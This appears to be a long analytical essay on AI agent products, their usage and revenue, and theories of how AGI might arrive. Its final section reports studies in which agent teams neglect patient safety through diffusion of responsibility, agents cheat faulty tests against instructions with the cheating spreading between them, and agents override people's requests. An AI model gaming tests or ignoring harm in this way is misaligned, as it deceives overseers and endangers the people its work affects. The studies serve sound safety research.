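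According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, every conversation now starts as a chat, and Claude uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs them. OpenAI asks people to choose between Chat, Work and Codex, while Anthropic lets the model make much the same choice. Anthropic's design is probably the clearest product evidence for the forecast of a single conversation. But five weeks later Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, a separate app in which Claude works as a proactive agent, so it evidently didn't think everything belonged in one app.

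Anthropic redesigned the desktop version of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, in April to support agents working in parallel. In May it added a way to coordinate multiple agents to the service where developers run their own agents. OpenAI kept Codex as a separate view when it merged its apps, with a side panel for reviewing code changes.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promoted Muse, the company's rival to dots, as a future peer of Instagram and WhatsApp. Most startups have also chosen messaging. People delegate work to Town by messaging an AI avatar, and Instinct, which became popular in Silicon Valley before dots appeared, is a messaging agent for personal use.

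Cursor and Google's Antigravity are coding environments, so their users work with files and panels even when only one agent is running.

| Product | Agents on one job | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | One | Conversation, sometimes with a generated interface |
| GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT | One or several | Conversation |
| Codex | One, or several with subagents | Panels for code and for watching agents |
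| ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork | One or several | Conversation for small jobs, panels when there is a lot to approve |
| Dots | One, or several if the dot manages other work | Conversation, plus an activity view |
| Muse | Hard to tell from outside | Mostly conversation |
| Claude Code | One, or several with subagents | A text window, or panels in the desktop version |
| Cursor and Antigravity | One or several | A code editor |

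The kind of work predicts the interface better than the number of agents. Companies give programmers panels so they can inspect code, but use a conversation for errands because the user usually has only the result to inspect.

### How many people use them

Chat is far ahead in number of users. ChatGPT had reached 1 billion weekly users by August, according to the trade site Arabian Reseller, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion at its developer conference in September.

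Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in July. That was about half of one percent of ChatGPT's audience, and even fivefold growth by the autumn would have brought it to only about 2%. But Codex had just over a million users in the whole month of February, so weekly use must have risen roughly fivefold or more in five months. More than 1 million of the July users were doing work outside software development. They began using Codex before OpenAI offered ChatGPT Work, which suggests that many people wanted an agent for office work badly enough to use a product meant for programmers.

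Anthropic publishes less, but Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes the company's claim that adoption of Cowork "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". The comparison somewhat favors Cowork, because Claude Code was a new kind of tool for programmers in February 2025, whereas Cowork went on sale a year later to a much larger group of existing customers, most of whom could use it without knowing how to program.

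User counts also depend on what companies give away. In August OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats but kept limits on file uploads, images and other tools, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT Free Users Can Now Enjoy Unlimited Text Chats*. Such a change will increase the number of chat messages whether or not people get more done.

### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale has the best public figures on what customers pay for. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese financial news site, gives the company's split between usage-based and subscription revenue.

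| Period | Billed by usage | Subscriptions | Share billed by usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.80 billion | $0.79 billion | 83% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.06 billion | $3.22 billion | 80% |

The table shows that businesses building on Claude bring Anthropic much more revenue than people with a monthly plan, but it doesn't separate agents from chat. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude pays by usage, while someone who uses Claude Code all day may pay for a subscription. The share billed by usage fell slightly even as agents were spreading.

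Spending per person is more informative. In the third quarter of 2026, employers paid less than $75 a month on average for each Claude Enterprise user who didn't use Claude Code. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much. A firm with 95 office workers at $75 each and five very heavy Claude Code users at $1,500 each would pay $7,125 a month for the first group and $7,500 for the second, so five people would account for just over half the bill.

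Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that Claude Code as a whole was already bringing in more than $2.5 billion at a yearly rate in February 2026, or about $210 million a month. Anthropic doesn't break out the rest of that month's revenue, so Claude Code's share has to be estimated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.6 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, or $1.6 billion a month. On those figures, Claude Code earned at least an eighth of Anthropic's revenue early in the year, not counting the coding agents that other companies build on Claude.

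Claude Code's revenue is strong evidence that businesses will pay for agents that do long pieces of work, at least in programming. It is weaker evidence that those agents do the most demanding work, because the bill rises with the number of tokens and an agent can use many tokens on a dull job. It is hardly evidence for orchestrated products, since Claude Code is built around one general agent. The revenue would look the same whether a heavy user ran a team of subagents or one agent for ten hours a day.

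High revenue from agents also comes with high costs. Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, according to an amended version of the filing summarised in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It still went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing capacity.

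### Reasons that have little to do with ability

Companies would have good reason to promote agents even if chat could do everything as well. OpenAI gives away text chat but meters Work and Codex, and more complex tasks use more of a subscriber's allowance. Its Pro plans, which cost $100, $200 and $500 a month, differ largely in how much Work and Codex they include. According to the Financial Times report, most people use ChatGPT for free, and OpenAI's executives see it as a way to introduce customers to more valuable products.

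Anthropic similarly records the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing, along with advertising and payments to partners. This classifies free chat as a cost of finding customers, though free users may also have other value to the company.

Meta has a different incentive. Muse is free, and Zuckerberg has said that Meta will pay for it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta can earn that cut if Muse buys a pair of shoes, but not if it only describes them. So Meta would want Muse to act, even for a customer who would have been satisfied with an answer.

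Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also had to appeal to investors. The Financial Times linked the ChatGPT overhaul to OpenAI's need for revenue before a planned share sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to list its shares on Nasdaq, sorts AI products into three generations: chatbots, assistants inside a single application, and "virtual collaborators" that take a goal and work on it for a long time. The third generation is the one Anthropic most wants to sell. The filing's revenue figures deserve much more trust than its account of the generations, because a company can be sued over false figures in a prospectus.

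Competition probably explains much of the timing. The Codex app followed Cowork by three weeks, dots appeared a week after Zuckerberg heavily promoted Muse, and Claude Duet followed dots by three weeks. Each company was probably afraid of being left behind, but models had probably also just become good enough to work unattended, and the launch dates don't show how much each factor mattered.

Cost also affects who can use these agents. At first, people needed at least a $100-a-month Pro plan to get a dot on a personal account (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI told Ortiz that it could extend dots to the Plus plan in December because its models had become more efficient. The agent Plus subscribers got was cheaper to run, but not necessarily more capable than the one Pro subscribers had been using since September.

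Demand for dots is still hard to judge. OpenAI didn't count their work against subscribers' allowances for the first month. Plus subscribers now get dots at no extra cost, as do businesses on the Enterprise plan until 13 January. OpenAI has also redesigned its mobile app to put dots in the bottom tab bar, where people will open them out of curiosity. Demand will be easier to judge when subscribers have to decide whether a task such as finding a cheaper internet contract is worth part of their monthly allowance.

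## What the answer changes in expectations of AGI

A lab that trained AGI as a single model could recognise it from the model's test results. AGI assembled from many systems might not arrive at an identifiable moment, because the ability could build up gradually as people connect existing agents, tools and data. The difference also affects how soon AGI might come, how fast it would change ordinary work and which safety tests would catch a problem.

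### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest account of general intelligence without a general agent. Many AI safety researchers at the time pictured advanced AI as one powerful agent with its own goals. Drexler thought they should look at the services AI systems provide to people.

A service performs a bounded task and then stops. In one of Drexler's examples, a translation system could know more psychology, history and geophysics than any person, since all of it helps with translating books, and still do nothing but translate. With enough such services, AI could do any task people do. He calls the result comprehensive AI services.

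No fixed list of services could cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet, so he includes the service of making new ones. When someone describes a need, AI systems interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, suggest designs, build and test one, and monitor it in use. For example, if no existing service could read a supplier's handwritten receipts, the small firm's owner could ask for one that does. General ability belongs to the whole arrangement, including its capacity to create new services. Agents can be among the products, but the arrangement doesn't depend on them.

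He makes a similar argument about AI that improves AI. Advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up human tasks, including those that make up AI research. A large collection of tools would be enough if each sped up some part of the work, so this doesn't require an agent that rewrites itself.

Drexler had imagined a specialised system behind each specialised service. When he revisited the report in 2023, he accepted that one general language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complicated, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed. But he still thought his overall picture fitted, because developers were adapting general models to particular jobs with extra training and prompts, and he expected the best services to combine several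 models.

### Do tools turn into agents?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in 2016 that tools tend to become agents, for two reasons. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a competitor that lets its AI act will be faster and cheaper. An AI that chooses its own actions can also learn better, because it can decide which experiment to run, which data to look at and how long to think. The second reason implies that a company that only wanted a good adviser would still do best to train an agent.

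The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo responded to Drexler's report in early 2019. Both took his picture seriously but doubted it would last. One of critics' two main worries was that the parts of a system can adapt to one another when a lab trains it as a whole, whereas separate services have to communicate in ways that somebody fixed in advance. The other was that some work doesn't divide neatly into bounded tasks. Running a company, for example, means constantly deciding what to do next, and a person who did this by ordering one service at a time would delay everything.

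As of December 2026, the critics look mostly right about products. OpenAI trained Deep Research on whole tasks instead of chaining separate models, and now sells dots, which can act without waiting for a request. Gwern's second reason has also held up, because reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks has produced much of the recent progress.

Drexler was closer to the truth about how companies develop AI. They mostly train a model centrally and then release it with fixed weights, so it doesn't rewrite itself while it works. They also design, price and restrict agents as products. He was wrong mainly about how general each part would be. Companies now sell one general model as many services, and a growing number of those services are agents. This supports the forecast of one general model, but it leaves open how many copies of the model work on a job.

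### Patchwork AGI

In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) update Drexler's idea for a world that already has agents. They propose that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone, and call this "patchwork AGI".

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent plans the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to look for trends. Together they can write a report that none of them could write alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow for economic reasons. The strongest model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and somebody has to direct each job to the right agent. Shared protocols already let agents find and use one another's skills, and agents may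 eventually buy skills too.

The change could be sudden if the parts already exist, because a better orchestrator could turn a weak network into a strong one. It could also go unnoticed, because labs test the models they train and nobody would have trained this network as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of abilities. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

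The paper's example is already out of date. A single agent in ChatGPT Work or Claude Cowork can search, read filings, run code and write the report. The paper also pointed out that most models could only manage software tasks of under three hours, but the best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A patchwork needs agents that each lack some ability another has, and leading models have fewer gaps every year. Cost is the better argument for a patchwork, since a cheap specialist may remain worth using after a general model can do the same job.

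A simpler argument for modular AI, from 2023, also relied on efficiency. ChatGPT often made illegal moves in chess, but a product that passed its games to the chess program Stockfish would beat any human. The first system to look like AGI might therefore be one that hands each task to a specialized program. Even a general model that could learn to play well might use Stockfish, just as people who could learn to do long multiplication in their heads use a calculator. The argument seems right, but a model that calls Stockfish is still a single agent.

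*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that OpenAI used a large number of agents together for its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. This is strong evidence that a group of agents can do extremely hard work, but weaker evidence for a patchwork that emerges unnoticed, because one company ran the whole group on a problem it had chosen.

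### Does an assembly count as AGI?

Some researchers would judge a system only by its performance, regardless of how it produces its answers. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test a system on each and compare its results with those of a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and a bare model's score wouldn't show how the product behaves. They add that the human brain has modules too.

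Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of historical knowledge also stops measuring memory if the system can search the web. They would at least give the people in the comparison the same tools. That works for a search engine but less well for an orchestrator with twenty subagents, since comparing it with one person seems unfair and a person managing twenty others would effectively be a company.

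Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for AGI in *A Definition of AGI*. They define it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measure it with ten abilities adapted from human intelligence tests, each worth 10%. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to make up for a serious weakness. For example, an agent that can't form memories may reread a long file of notes every time it starts work. This works for a short project, but after several weeks the notes become expensive to read and hard to navigate.

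How much one gap should lower the total depends on how one averages. A generalised mean of *n* scores is

*M*ₚ = ((1/*n*) × Σ *x*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*)

A lower *p* gives more weight to the weakest scores, such as a 1% on one ability when a system scores 100% on the other nine. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models over a range of values of *p*, on the grounds that general intelligence means being good enough in every area.

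| Kind of average | *p* | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 90% |
| Geometric | close to 0 | 63% |
| Harmonic | −1 | 9% |

The ordinary average makes sense if strengths can make up for weaknesses, and the harmonic average if the worst ability limits everything else. Adding a part to an assembly can fix the weak score, but only if the other parts use it when they should. For example, a memory service doesn't help an agent that doesn't check it.

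The same dispute applies to GPT-6 Astra, which did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning. One could say that the harness revealed an ability Astra already had, or that it added to Astra's ability.

The performance view is more useful for questions about jobs or danger. If an assembly can do an accountant's work, it affects the accountant whether it contains one model or fifty. Hendrycks and colleagues' warning is more useful for forecasting, because a workaround that succeeds on today's tasks may fail on next year's. A sensible test would be to give the assembly a kind of task nobody built a part for. If it can make the missing part itself, as in Drexler's service for creating services, it has a good claim to be general. If engineers have to step in, some of the general intelligence is theirs, as it was with the handcrafted ARC-AGI-3 harness that helped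 Claude only on the game its designers knew.

Definitions also differ on whether AGI has to act on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions based on human intelligence tests leave out autonomy and don't specify whether performing well on request is enough. A collection of services that only respond to requests could therefore be AGI on one reading but not on another. Tomašev and colleagues would even apply a weaker sense of AGI to a network that pays people to do narrow or physical jobs, provided the network sets the objectives and coordinates the work.

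### The complexity brake and METR's estimate

Lambert, who doubts that one model will run everything, also expects a "complexity brake" on progress. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves coined the term in 2011, when they argued that each step towards understanding intelligence requires more specialised knowledge than the last. Similarly, as an AI lab's systems acquire more training stages, data sources and tools, each improvement takes more work to find and is more likely to break something else.

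The slowdown should be greater when every part of an assembly interacts with every other part. An assembly of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 parts have 10 possible interactions and 20 parts have 190. An orchestrator that handles all the communication would reduce this to one connection per part, but it would have to interpret messages from all of them.

The best evidence on whether progress is slowing is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed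 about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. A level of ability that was four years away at the old pace would be two years away at twice that pace, almost three at 1.4 times and more than three and a half at 1.1 times. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

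METR's estimate measures progress after any increase in difficulty. If each improvement takes twice as much work as it used to and AI lets the company do four times as much work, progress still doubles. Lambert could therefore be right that research is getting harder, but at Anthropic the help from AI seems to be more than making up for it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

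Faster progress probably makes it more likely that advanced AI will arrive as one general model. If models improve twice as fast, a hand-built component that would have been useful for a year before models could do without it will be useful for only six months. But METR's evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers. At a company with unusual records and unwritten rules, the model may improve much faster than the company's ability to use it.

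### AGI could arrive long before most people use it

If AGI depends on tailored products, it could spread slowly even after it exists. Suppose 10,000 firms want it, and a team needs three months to fit it to each firm's software, permissions and rules. Two hundred teams could serve 800 firms a year, so the last firm would wait more than 12 years. If an equally capable general assistant needs only one week of a team's help to learn a firm's setup, the same teams could serve every firm in about a year.

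The difference in how fast the two would be adopted depends on whether AI can do the work of integrating itself into an organization. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would do most of that work. Drexler's development services could do it too, so expecting many systems doesn't have to mean expecting slow adoption. Adoption would be slow if it depended on something AI can't speed up, such as a regulator's approval or a manager's willingness to let AI run the payroll.

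Tomašev and colleagues compare this with electricity and information technology, where firms had to reorganise before they benefited. Measured productivity can fall at first, because firms pay for the changes before they see the results. Tomašev and colleagues think high costs of deploying agents would delay patchwork AGI, because the network would stay sparse. A lab that builds AGI as one model doesn't need a dense network of customers, so slow adoption would delay only AGI's effects.

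AI labs can fit agents to their own work before the rest of the economy does, because they know their own software. Capability could therefore keep rising quickly while most offices changed very little, and someone who judged AI by national productivity figures would badly underestimate it. Slow adoption might still hold back capability indirectly, because labs need revenue to pay for computing power.

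### What a test of one model can miss

Drexler thought stable products with a specific purpose would be easier to test before release. That is reasonable for each product, but testing products separately doesn't guarantee that they will behave well together. Developers mostly test alignment using one agent and one user, and three studies from autumn 2026 found that agents can behave much worse in groups.

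In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The models therefore had to decide how to trade lives against money.

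Either one agent built the program, or a project manager divided the work among eight coders running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company therefore can't assume a team will be safe because the model is safe alone, or because a team did well on another task.

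Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part, so teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to fix the harm when they saw it. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 points more of the cases than a team's. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. Diffusion of responsibility explained the recommender results less well.

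Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best solution was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The study covered only Claude models and tasks with impossible goals, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work.

Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could report the fault or cheat, against instructions, by writing code just to pass the test. The cheating rate among GPT-5.6 Luna agents rose from 7% when they worked alone to 94% once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

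If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. A rate that might seem tolerable in a test of single agents may therefore be too high for a group. Vaid found that a single accepted cheat was enough to make most of the other agents cheat too.

An AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat, approving only one of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still went on to cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

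Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. But cheating doesn't always spread. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any of the experiments that included it, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Testing each model alone might not have revealed which ones would copy cheating teammates, since some that did so rarely cheated by themselves.

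Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people but have to share a limited resource. Researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers' agents competed to get fixes into a release before a deadline, and patients' agents needed urgent appointments at a clinic that was already full. The table compares one coordinator that served everyone with separate agents that could message one another. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without anyone else permanently losing theirs. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

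| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents often placed an order before reading the message about it. They also made changes that violated the request in 65% to 77% of attempts, depending on the model.

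As the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

Paliskara and colleagues found good fixes, but a different one for each setting. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' score to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. For group orders, the researchers prevented an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. With this rule, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when the agents simply tried again.

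These results matter even if the forecast of one general assistant is correct. A dot or a Muse agent may be a single agent behind one conversation, but it will have to deal with other people's agents whenever their owners want the same appointment or share a dinner order. OpenAI can test a thousand dots together and give them a coordinator, but it can't do that for a dot and a Muse agent trying to book the same table, because Meta runs the Muse agent.
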